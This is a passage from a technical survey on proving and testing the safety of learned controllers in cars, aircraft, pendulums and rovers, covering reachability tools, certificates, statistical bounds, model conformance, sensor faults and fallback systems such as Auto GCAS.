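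The one-variable system from earlier shows how quickly the computed range can become too wide. Without disturbance, the system is x⁺ = 1.2x + u. If the trained policy amounts to u = −0.7x, the deviation halves at every step. A tool that starts from |x| ≤ 0.1 and stores only the separate ranges of x and u must allow for x = 0.1 together with u = 0.07, although the policy never gives that command in that state. The tool therefore computes the next range of x as ±0.19, when the true range is ±0.05. After five steps, the computed range is ±2.5 and the true one is ±0.003. On the ninth step, even with commands capped at 1, the computed range passes the safety limit of 10, so the tool cannot prove that the policy is safe, although it is.

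Tran and colleagues avoided the problem by describing states and commands with the same variables, which preserves the link between them. They found the entire region of starting conditions from which the brake is safe in the model. The errors in an older method based on polyhedra grew too fast to allow a proof.

The shape of the sets also affects precision. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box of twice its area to enclose it, so a tool that uses boxes loses precision whenever the machine turns. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives this as the likely reason its tool, CLIPPER, was slower than a rival on steered vehicles. CLIPPER treats all the time steps as one long calculation and encloses each nonlinear part between two linear functions. If the result is too loose, it splits the range of a state variable or of a unit in the network and checks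 the parts separately. It can do this at any time step, which gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set into the same number of parts.

### What current tools can handle

Developers of these tools compare them every year in the ARCH competition, which has a category for machines with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table shows the results for eight of the benchmarks.

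| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | Two tools proved it safe, in 67 s and 14 min |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Two tools proved it reaches its altitude, in 33 s and 58 min |
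| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | Two tools proved it safe, in 135 s and 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | All four tools proved it safe, in 2 to 33 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | One tool succeeded, with starting ranges cut to 40% |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it for the full set of starting states |

The networks are small, normally with at most a thousand units, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. Apart from the cart-pole, the tasks last 10 to 50 control steps. The sets of starting states are often tiny. In the attitude control benchmark, each of the six state variables may vary by only 0.01. A proof of this kind covers one short manoeuvre, whereas an invariant set guarantees that a fallback stays safe for as long as it runs.

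Progress has been slow by this measure. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. A year later, Sasaki and colleagues found that the verdicts from the tools that took part again were essentially unchanged, although one tool had become much faster. They mention reinforcement learning as the training method only for the docking and navigation controllers. Several of the other controllers learned to imitate an existing controller, so the competition provides limited evidence about policies trained by trial and error.

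The navigation results suggest that engineers who can still change the training may be able to make a network faster to verify. Both networks have the same size and do the same task, but the first learned from single points and the second from whole sets of uncertain states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

A verification result can also depend on how the model represents time. In the single pendulum benchmark, three tools proved the controller correct for a computer that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the command changes continuously, and found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous physics with discrete steps and also found that the specification fails. Before relying on a proof, engineers should check that the timing it assumes matches that of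 the machine's computer.

### Unlimited horizons and failed proofs

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes closed-loop verifiers as fundamentally limited to finite horizons because their errors compound. This is fair for most results, but, as with a fallback's recoverable region, the proof holds indefinitely once a newly computed set of reachable states lies inside the previous one.

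*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) reports such proofs for five cruise controllers. The proofs cover about 96% of the starting states from which braking could still prevent a collision. They were easier to obtain because the model had only two variables, relative distance and relative speed. The controllers also divide the states into a finite grid and give one fixed command in each cell, so the tool never has to estimate what the network might output.

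None of the five controllers passed at first. ReachECO, a tool by Kresse and colleagues, repairs a policy by changing its commands in selected cells. When a computed set could lead to a collision, the tool searches for a safer command there. If the car is already going too fast for any command to help, the tool goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence of two commands, then three, and so on. It then chooses one command per cell that satisfies all the repairs together. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining the controllers with a penalty for violations, instead of repairing them, made some much worse, and none was free of violations in tests.

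A failed proof does not show that a policy is unsafe. In another of Kresse and colleagues' tests, a policy for steering a car had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Changing the commands in 39 cells made a proof possible. The simulated runs had almost never visited several of those cells, so the possible violation may have been a rare failure that the simulations missed, or it may have been produced by the over-approximation. Engineers can investigate such a case by simulating runs that start in the suspect cells, though only finding a violation would settle it.

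### Learned certificates and their checks

Engineers can train a second network to serve as a barrier function for the policy, instead of following the machine step by step. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) require such a function B to be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. Under the policy's commands, B must also meet the earlier barrier condition, Ḃ + α(B) ≥ 0, wherever B ≥ 0.

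Since training alone does not prove that these conditions hold, a verifier searches for a state that violates one. Engineers add this state to the training data, retrain both networks and repeat until the verifier finds no more such states or time runs out.

The search takes a lot of computation because it covers the whole state space, which grows as quickly with the number of variables as the grids described earlier. Checking a single path through that space takes far less. Henzinger and colleagues measured verification time on a simulation with six state variables in which one satellite approaches another. A certificate with two layers of eight units took 50 seconds to verify, and one with four layers took 253 seconds. For eight layers of 16 units, the verifier had not produced a result after two hours.

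They therefore propose checking the certificate during operation, and only where the machine may soon be. At each step, a monitor uses the model and the limits on the commands to calculate a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a fixed time. If this region touches the unsafe set, the monitor checks the certificate along the part of its boundary inside the region. If a condition fails there, the fallback takes over. The monitor does not need access to the policy.

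A check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the safety theorem holds only if every check finishes in time, so engineers would need to know the longest time a check can take, and Henzinger and colleagues note that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified region. With a certificate known to be wrong, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Some of those alarms may concern states that the satellite would never have reached. A short lookahead avoids them but may leave the fallback too little time to act.

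### Learned filters that engineers can verify

A learned filter is usually as hard to verify as a learned policy. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) make verification easier by fixing the filter's form in advance. Like a predictive safety filter, theirs solves a quadratic program to find the command closest to the policy's proposal. They use reinforcement learning to learn the program's constraints, which engineers would normally derive from a model.

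Because the form is simple, safety can be checked by solving a single optimisation problem. The task is to find the state in a chosen safe set, and the proposed command, for which the filtered command would take the machine furthest outside that set. If the machine stays inside even in this worst case, the filter keeps it there whatever the policy proposes. The problem is hard to solve exactly, but the sum-of-squares methods used for barrier certificates can give a bound good enough for a proof.

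The certificate has more conditions than the title suggests. As with other "model-free" methods, only the training does without a model, and the proof needs an exact linear model of the machine. The proof also assumes that the computer solves each optimization problem fully, but the trained filter stops after a few iterations, typically ten. The theorem as printed does not check whether the learned constraints have a solution in every safe state, and the search for the worst case leaves out states without one. It also does not check whether the filtered command stays within the motors' limits. Engineers would have to prove both separately.

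Yin and colleagues report simulations but no completed certificate, so the evidence for their filter's safety is statistical so far. In 100 episodes of the hardest test of balancing a pole on a cart, the unfiltered controller broke a constraint in 85% of steps, an ordinary network trained as a filter in 9.6%, and the new filter in none, which is a good result for such a small filter.

### What clean trials show

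If a policy fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. For 100 clean runs, this gives the 3% limit mentioned earlier, which also applies to Yin and colleagues' episodes. For 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%. One failure in the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

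To support a claim that a policy meets commercial aviation's threshold of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of trials without a failure. Trials are enough to establish moderate rates, such as how often the policy needs its fallback. If the fallback takes control 100 times in 1,000 hours, the true rate is probably between 0.08 and 0.12 per hour, provided the takeovers are independent.

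The formula applies only if the trials resemble the conditions of use and the policy stays the same throughout, so the count of trials restarts from zero after any retraining. Time steps within one run are not independent trials, because a car that is safe now is very likely to be safe a tenth of a second later.

Choosing the policy with the best test result can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose engineers train 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and test each in 3,000 runs. Any one version has only a 5% chance of finishing with no failures, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the engineers pick that version and use the same runs to claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the evidence doesn't support their claim. They need to test the chosen version again in new runs.

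### Conformal bounds and changed conditions

Conformal prediction uses the measured errors from past trials to set a limit on the next error, whereas a count of failures leaves out how close each trial came to failing. Suppose engineers make 99 test stops with the car and record how many metres each one runs past the predicted stopping distance. If the 95th smallest result is 3 m, the next stop will exceed the prediction by at most 3 m with a probability of at least 95%, so the policy or the filter can brake 3 m earlier.

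For n trials and a permitted error probability δ, the limit is the result at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The method works for any shape of distribution, provided the trials and the next use are exchangeable, meaning that any order of their results is equally likely.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 stops the engineers might have recorded. For the set they actually have, the true probability is typically a couple of percentage points higher or lower. Conformal bounds also require many trials to establish very low failure rates. A failure rate of δ needs at least 1/δ − 1 trials, which for one in a billion is again about a billion.

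When the environment changes, exchangeability fails and the bound may no longer hold. If all 99 stops were on dry roads and 10% of later trips are on wet ones, the method guarantees nothing for the wet trips, so the guaranteed probability over all later trips drops from 95% to 85.5%. Engineers can collect new data, or widen the bound if they can put an upper limit on how much the distribution has changed.

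The engineers can cause such a change themselves. Once the car brakes 3 m earlier, it brakes from different states, and retraining the policy changes those states again. They should therefore calibrate the bound on the final system. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that each learned component come with a written statement of the conditions under which it should work, and report an "unknown" status when those conditions do not hold. On a wet road, the status of the braking bound would be "unknown", and the filter could use a larger margin.

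### Searching for failures

Falsification searches for starting states and disturbances that make the policy fail, whereas random trials mostly cover easy cases. A search program simulates a run, records the smallest safety margin, changes the conditions to try to reduce it, and repeats. For the car, it might vary the starting speed, the grip of the road and the sensor error. The size of the network hardly matters because the program only has to run the policy in simulation.

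Finding a violation can also be much faster than proving safety. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach took 14 minutes to prove the double pendulum's first controller safe, but only 0.4 seconds to find a violation by the second, starting from the highest permitted value of every variable. The organisers call the second controller "more robust" and test it against a stricter specification. Rounding errors can make a safe run look unsafe, so CORA and JuliaReach both confirm a violation with set-based calculations before reporting it.

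One confirmed violation disproves the claim that the policy is safe in the model, but it does not show how often the policy fails or whether the real machine would fail too. A search that finds no violation supports a much weaker conclusion. The 3/n rule cannot be used to bound the failure rate, because the program chose its trials instead of drawing them from normal use. Failures may also be confined to a very small region. If they occur only when each of six variables lies within a particular 1% of its range, they fill one part in a trillion of the space, and the search will find them only if the safety margin shrinks gradually toward that region.

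Rare-event simulation also concentrates on dangerous cases, but corrects for this to estimate a failure rate. One form, importance sampling, makes dangerous conditions more common and gives each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose one trip in 10,000 is on ice, and the policy crashes on 20% of those trips and no others. Ordinary simulation would need about five million trips to record 100 crashes. Engineers can instead simulate 500 icy trips, record about 100 crashes and multiply the 20% crash rate by 1/10,000, which gives 2 crashes per 100,000 trips.

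Another form, called splitting, breaks a rare failure into more common stages. If 1% of simulated flights bring a quadrotor within 1 m of the ceiling, 1% of the flights continued from there come within 10 cm, and 1% of those hit the ceiling, the collision rate is one in a million. With 10,000 flights per stage, the estimate takes 30,000 flights and records about 100 events at each stage. Direct simulation would need 100 million flights to record about 100 collisions.

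Both forms can miss kinds of failure that the engineers did not expect. If the car also crashes on dry roads when the sun is low, the icy trips will not reveal it, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of a problem. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the simulator. If ice is ten times as common as the engineers assumed, crashes on ice will be ten times as common as estimated.

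### What engineers can write about each result

For each method, the table shows the strongest claim that a good result supports and what a test report must state alongside that claim.

| Method | Claim after a good result | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability over a fixed horizon | From every listed starting state, the model breaks no rule for T steps | Starting set, T, model, timing and disturbance bound |
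| Reachability with sets that stop growing | The same, for any length of time | The same, without T |
| Certificate verified in advance | The policy keeps the model safe indefinitely from every state where B ≥ 0 | Model, disturbance bound and the tool that checked B |
| Certificate monitored in operation | When no alarm sounds, the model stays safe for the next h seconds | h, the longest checking time and the states from which the fallback can recover |
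| Verified learned filter | Whatever the policy proposes, the model stays in the chosen set | Linear model, proof that a solution always exists, and command limits |
| n clean trials | With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most 3/n per trial | Test conditions, version of the policy and how engineers selected it |
| Conformal bound | The next error is below the limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ | Source and date of the data, and conditions that would invalidate them |
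| Falsification | A search of N runs found no violation | Search method and ranges, with no failure rate |
| Rare-event simulation | The estimated failure rate in the simulator is p, with its margin of error | Assumed probabilities and the kinds of failure covered |

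## When the model, the sensors or the timing are wrong

The fallback's safety proof holds only while its assumptions about the model, the sensors, the timing and the surroundings are true. If one of them is false, the filter may approve a command after which the fallback can no longer keep the machine safe.

### Brakes weaker than the model assumes

At 20 m/s, the filter from the earlier example lets the policy accelerate if the wall is at least 42.8 m away, a distance calculated for brakes that deliver 5 m/s². If the policy accelerates at that distance, the car is 40.8 m from the wall a tenth of a second later, travelling at 20.2 m/s, and the fallback brakes fully. With brakes that deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 20.2²/(2 × 4) = 51 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(20.2² − 2 × 4 × 40.8), or about 9 m/s.

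Even a small error matters when the fallback takes over at the last moment. If the car has no spare distance, it hits the wall at v√(1 − b′/b), where b is the assumed deceleration and b′ the real one. Brakes 20% weaker than assumed leave the car with 45% of its initial speed at the wall, and brakes only 2% weaker still leave it with 14%, or 2.9 m/s.

The usual remedy is a robust margin. If the filter assumes braking at only 4 m/s², the threshold rises from 42.8 m to 53.0 m, and a car with good brakes stops about 10 m short of the wall.

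A fallback can also estimate the model error while it runs and compensate for it, as in L1-Simplex, which Zhong and colleagues describe. This works only while the actuators are below their limits. A car that is already braking fully, for example, cannot brake harder to compensate.

### Measuring the error with conformance tests

To choose a margin, engineers need to know how much the machine's behaviour can differ from the model's. A model is reachset-conformant if the set of outputs it predicts for each time step contains every output the machine could produce. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this property is necessary and sufficient for safety results to carry over from the model to the machine. Engineers can check it only against recordings of the machine. They must also verify the fallback with a tool that computes sets at least as large as those used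 in the conformance test, because smaller sets might leave out recorded behaviour.

Some proofs need a closer match between the model and the real system than reachset conformance provides. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) describes two stricter kinds of conformance. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each recorded sequence of outputs as a whole, so that results about the order of events, such as "the car stops and then stays stopped", carry over to the real system. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the sequence of states as well, so engineers need recordings of the full state. They should aim for simulation conformance if the fallback's proof relies on an invariant set, because such a set is defined in terms of the state.

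Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a car's brake on a test bench. They recorded eight brake applications from 100 km/h with the disc cold, hot, wet or previously corroded, and built the model in three steps:

1. Write equations for the brake pressure and friction, and fit six unknown parameters to the recordings.
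2. Add an error of limited size to each parameter.
3. Calculate the limits that keep the predicted sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement.

Lützow and colleagues used six of the recordings to set the limits, and the predicted sets also contained the other two. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If engineers calculate p limits from n recordings, the average probability that the sets contain the next recording is at least 1 − p/(n + 1). With six limits and six recordings, this lower bound is only 14%. Raising it to 99% would take 599 recordings, and 99.9% would take 5,999. They also fitted the six parameters to the same recordings, although their method calls for separate data.

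The formula covers only brake applications like the recorded ones. All eight used the same pressure command and lasted 1.5 seconds, so the formula is not guaranteed to hold for gentler braking or for the rest of a longer stop.

Engineers can test components separately and combine the models, which is useful when a supplier keeps a component's design secret. Lützow and colleagues prove that the combined model is conformant if each part is. But every part adds limits to the formula. Their neural network model of the hydraulic unit has 18 limits and their friction model has three, so the formula gives no guarantee with eight recordings.

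Even an improvement to the machine can invalidate the model. When Lützow and colleagues doubled the gain of the pressure controller, pressure built up faster than the model allowed, and the measurements left the predicted set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. Recalculating the limits with one new recording made the limit on the torque error 2.7 times as large. Until engineers have recorded the changed machine, they can widen the limits by judgement and repeat the safety analysis, but they have no statistical guarantee.

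### Comparing predicted with measured motion

Engineers can make the same comparison while the machine is operating. A monitor predicts the set of states the machine could reach by the next check and raises an alarm if the measured state lies outside it. For the car with weak brakes, the measured speed exceeds the predicted speed by a further 0.1 m/s with each tenth of a second of full braking. If each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, the difference between two readings may be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s. After 0.3 seconds the excess is 0.3 m/s, which measurement error alone cannot explain, so the monitor can report a fault.

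By then the alarm is too late, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. The monitor must detect the fault while there is still distance to spare, but ordinary driving may not reveal it. If the policy commands only 2 m/s², brakes that can deliver no more than 4 m/s² will still respond normally. Engineers can schedule a short full-braking test when the road is clear, or widen the margin whenever a sensor detects rain. If a test shows weak brakes, the filter can switch to the 53.0 m threshold. A test without an alarm is evidence only for the conditions in which it took place.

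### Planning for the loss of a sensor

Most guarantees assume that the filter receives the true state or an estimate with a known maximum error. A margin can cover errors up to that maximum. If the distance reading may be 1 m too high and the speed reading 0.5 m/s too low, the threshold for the car rises from 42.8 m to 45.9 m.

No fixed margin is enough for a camera system that can fail completely. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway while a neural network estimated its position and heading from camera images. They had trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. They ran 20 simulations in which rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft left the runway in all of them.

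Their solution is a form of predictive control in which the fallback uses only measurements that engineers still trust when the network fails. For the aircraft, this is its speed, measured by internal encoders. At each step, the computer does the following:

1. Estimate the state with the network, allowing for an error of up to 1.3 m in position and 7° in heading.
2. Compute two plans that start with the same command. One pursues the task. The other uses only trusted measurements and must keep every possible state within the constraints until the machine reaches a recovery set.
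3. If the monitor detects no fault, execute the shared first command.
4. If it detects a fault, follow the fallback plan from the previous step and then stay in the recovery set.

A recovery set is an invariant set in which the machine can remain using only trusted measurements. For the aircraft, it consists of states in which the aircraft is stopped on the runway. The computer has to plan the fallback before the fault, because afterwards it can no longer determine where the aircraft is.

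The monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that is trained to reproduce its input and does so poorly for unfamiliar images. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using 100 runs in which the simulator supplied the true state. If m of these runs contain a perception fault, the probability that the aircraft breaks a constraint is at most δ + 1/(m + 1), where δ is a tolerance the engineers choose. Keeping this bound to 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults, and keeping it to 0.1% requires at least 1,000. With fewer faults, the monitor can meet the limit only by raising the alarm all the time.

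In 900 further runs, the rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting. With a total limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left it. False alarms were rare even at a limit of 5%. These runs drew their weather from the same distribution as the calibration runs. In other weather the bound becomes looser by an amount engineers generally cannot calculate. The proof also assumes that the trusted measurements are exact, so it would not cover a faulty speed encoder.

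### Two fallbacks for TaxiNet

The monitor in that design reacts to perception errors, but the size of an error does not reliably show whether the aircraft will leave the runway. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, therefore trained a detector to recognise images that lead the whole system to fail. They studied TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera and passes them to a simple steering rule. The simulated aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and fails if it moves 10 m or more from the centre line.

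First, they used about a million simulated camera views to approximate the set of states from which TaxiNet would leave the runway within 10 seconds. This took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days to simulate a run from every state. On one runway, TaxiNet mistook a side marking for the centre line in the morning but taxied safely from the same state at night, when the marking was hard to see.

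They then trained the detector on 240,000 labelled images taken at three airports in the morning and at night. They set its threshold so that it should recognise 99.5% of the images that lead to failure. The table shows how it performed in the evening, including at two airports it had not been trained on. Each cell gives the results for clear and overcast skies.

| Airport | In training data | Dangerous images recognised | All images classified correctly |
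|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5%, 98.3% | 90.5%, 94.8% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9%, 99.8% | 94.3%, 97.9% |
| Eielson | Yes | 99.2%, 98.7% | 98.8%, 98.9% |
| Newark | No | 98.1%, 98.8% | 89.0%, 91.1% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9%, 99.9% | 72.3%, 70.1% |

At Newark under clear skies, the detector missed 1.9% of the dangerous images, almost four times the intended rate. At San Francisco it missed very few, but it misclassified more than a quarter of all images, and most of those errors were false alarms. The conformal guarantee does not cover either result, because the calibration images came from other runways and times of day. The detector made most of its mistakes near the edge of the failure set, where a fallback has the least room to act.

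Chakraborty and colleagues tested two fallbacks. The first replaces the camera estimate with a simulated GPS reading with random errors of about 1 m and 1°. It clearly shrank the failure set, although they give no figure. The second keeps TaxiNet's steering but reduces the speed by 0.01 m/s for each image the detector flags. Because a slower aircraft drifts less while it turns, this cut the share of states that lead to failure from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction.

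The remaining 14.83% is too high for a fallback that has to guarantee safety. At 25 images per second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s. The analysis covers only the next 10 seconds, so in some cases the fallback may have delayed the failure rather than prevented it.

### Late decisions

The detector and the slowing fallback reduced TaxiNet's rate from 33 to 25 decisions per second, so the aircraft moves 20 cm between decisions instead of 15 cm. For the car at the edge of its safe set, a delay of one interval is enough to cause a crash. Suppose the fallback should brake when the car is 40.8 m from the wall at 20.2 m/s, but the command arrives 0.1 seconds late and the car keeps accelerating until then. The car starts braking 38.8 m from the wall at 20.4 m/s and hits it at about 5 m/s, even with perfect brakes.

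Engineers can allow for one late decision by raising the threshold to 45.7 m. Also allowing for braking at 4 m/s² and the sensor errors above raises it to 59.7 m, compared with 42.8 m for a perfect car. For network delays, Zhong and colleagues describe Net-Simplex, which computes a recoverable region that accounts for the longest possible delay.

Braking when a command is missing is safer than repeating the last command. This works only if the software that detects the missing command runs on time. Neural networks usually run on general-purpose operating systems such as Linux, which are built to be fast on average but can occasionally be slow. If the filter shares a processor or memory with the network, the network can delay the filter too.

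### Isolating the network from the safety functions

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, put the neural network and the fallback controller on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs Linux and the neural network. The other reads the sensors, runs the monitor and the fallback, and drives the motors. The network can affect the motors only by sending a proposed command to this second machine.

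They first used this design to balance a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The safe side updates the motor command every 4 milliseconds. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks whether the state lies inside an ellipsoid from which the fallback can recover and whether a fresh command has arrived from Linux. If either check fails, the fallback takes over. When the group pushed the pendulum too hard for the learned policy to keep it balanced, the fallback steadied it and then returned control to the policy.

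In 10,000 measurements, the longest time from sending the state to receiving the network's command was 3.976 milliseconds, just within the limit of 4. If the measurements are independent, the 3/n rule implies that up to 0.03% of commands could still be late, or one every 13 seconds at 250 commands per second. A late command would reduce performance but not safety, because the fallback would take over. The safe side's calculations each took a few microseconds.

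The isolation doesn't make up for gaps in the safety check. The monitor tests only the current state, so one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region, as in the car example. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that it never happened in their experiments. They also checked the ellipsoid by simulating states on its edge with model parameters varied by 5%, which is good evidence but not a proof.

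They then used the design on a wheeled rover in a corridor. The safe side relied only on a laser scanner, and the camera was part of the network's side. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe side limited its speed to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe side issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds, the time between laser scans.

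To simulate an attack, the group doubled the network's commands through its internet connection, raising the maximum speed it could command from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The safe side cut the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor. Nesti and colleagues had deliberately made the safety zones at the sides small, partly because the network could never command more than 1 m/s. The attack broke that assumption, and one successful run does not show that the zones are large enough at 2 m/s. The attacker also used a channel built for the test and did not try to break through the hypervisor. Three of the researchers hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

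### Other vehicles with their own behaviour

Other road users move, so the proof has to assume a limit on what they can do. Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 20 m/s. If the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 m to stop. The rear car needs 40 m, so a gap of 15 m is enough, ignoring the delay between checks. But if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops at once, the rear car hits the front car at about 16 m/s. Under the legal or passive safety that Krasowski and colleagues describe, this crash may not count as a safety violation because another vehicle caused it.

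Two machines can also collide when each has a filter that would be safe on its own. Suppose two cars drive towards each other on a single-lane road at 20 m/s, and each filter treats the other car as a wall. Each filter may let its car accelerate until the gap is 42.8 m, but the two cars together need twice that distance to stop, so they collide at almost 15 m/s each. Each filter has to account for the other car's motion, and if it assumes the other car will brake, the safety proof also depends on that car's fallback controller.

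A safety system that depends on another party's actions can fail if that party acts differently, as happened in a midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. The collision avoidance systems on an airliner and a cargo jet instructed the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. An air traffic controller had told the airliner to descend, and its crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

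### When stopping is dangerous

Many fallbacks end in a stop, which is safe only in some places. The car's fallback needs 40 m to stop it from 20 m/s. If the fallback takes over when a 10 m wide level crossing begins between 25 and 40 m ahead, a 5 m long car stops at least partly on the crossing. There the car needs a different fallback, such as driving on until it has cleared the crossing, and the filter must check in advance that the far side is free.

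Pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, but sometimes the safe response is to stay still. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it moved off again and dragged her about 6 m.

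Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that has to cross a busy road using a camera to determine its position. If the camera system fails, the drone must land, but not on the road, so they defined the recovery set as the ground on either side. The drone slowed down as it approached, while it could still land on the near side, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A comparison controller looked for a landing plan only after the camera had failed, and it came down on the road. The simulated drone had a perfect fault detector, so the test supports the planning method but does not evaluate fault detection. If the road were too wide for the drone to have a landing plan throughout the crossing, it would wait on the near side and never complete its task.

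## What has been run on real machines

The US Air Force has used a fallback system called Auto GCAS on its F-16s since 2014. It overrides the human pilot to pull the aircraft out of a dive, so its record is evidence about fallbacks but not about learned controllers. Learned controllers have flown a fighter, held a fusion plasma in place and run part of a chemical plant, but their records are shorter. Their fallbacks are usually conventional software or a person.

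### The rescue of May 2016

On 5 May 2016 (the date given in *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine), a student pilot from an allied country passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and a third time at 9,000. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, puts the start of the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots (about 1,210 km/h). The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

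Given an average descent of 900 feet per second, the automatic recovery came about four seconds after the first radio call. The instructor saw the danger in time but could not fly the student's aircraft.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and helped by pulling harder. Popular Science describes two similar rescues over Nevada, in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and assisted, but the Air Force Safety Center still credited the system with saving their lives. A fallback for an aircraft without a pilot would have to complete the recovery without such help.

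### How engineers tested the system

Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position, its performance limits and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, at the last moment that still avoids a crash. This fallback is conventionally engineered and has no learned part. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* notes that the system depends on GPS and the terrain database. An error in either could therefore make the prediction wrong.

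The main published evidence for its reliability comes from flight tests. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's combat units, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 test flights, which ended in autumn 2010. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate of at most 0.18% per recovery with 95% confidence, if the recoveries were independent and resembled those in service. The second condition is doubtful because test pilots choose their dives and know that a recovery is coming.

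The tests also changed the developers' minds about whether pilots should have final authority over the aircraft. Pilots wanted it, so the team first let them override the system at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog of the test team as saying that a 0.3-second override could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. In the 2016 dive, a 0.3-second delay would have lost about 270 feet, not counting any push in the wrong direction. The version in service still has an override, so a safety case for such a system has to cover what happens if a pilot uses it at the wrong moment.

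### Saves, failures and nuisance activations

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, the highest published count. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page has a date, and the counts may differ only because one rescue happened between them. Air Combat Command counted four saves by May 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the software.

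These counts are good evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes in which Auto GCAS was fitted and failed to save the aircraft. The laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies an intact aircraft into the ground. Even if the system had never failed, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would only show a success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence, so the 98% figure must rest on other evidence, such as analysis of past accidents.

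Unnecessary recoveries are even harder to assess, because the published record of saves doesn't include a count of them. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes the developers made after the main tests to the trajectory predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers, both to extend protection and to reduce the potential for nuisance activations.

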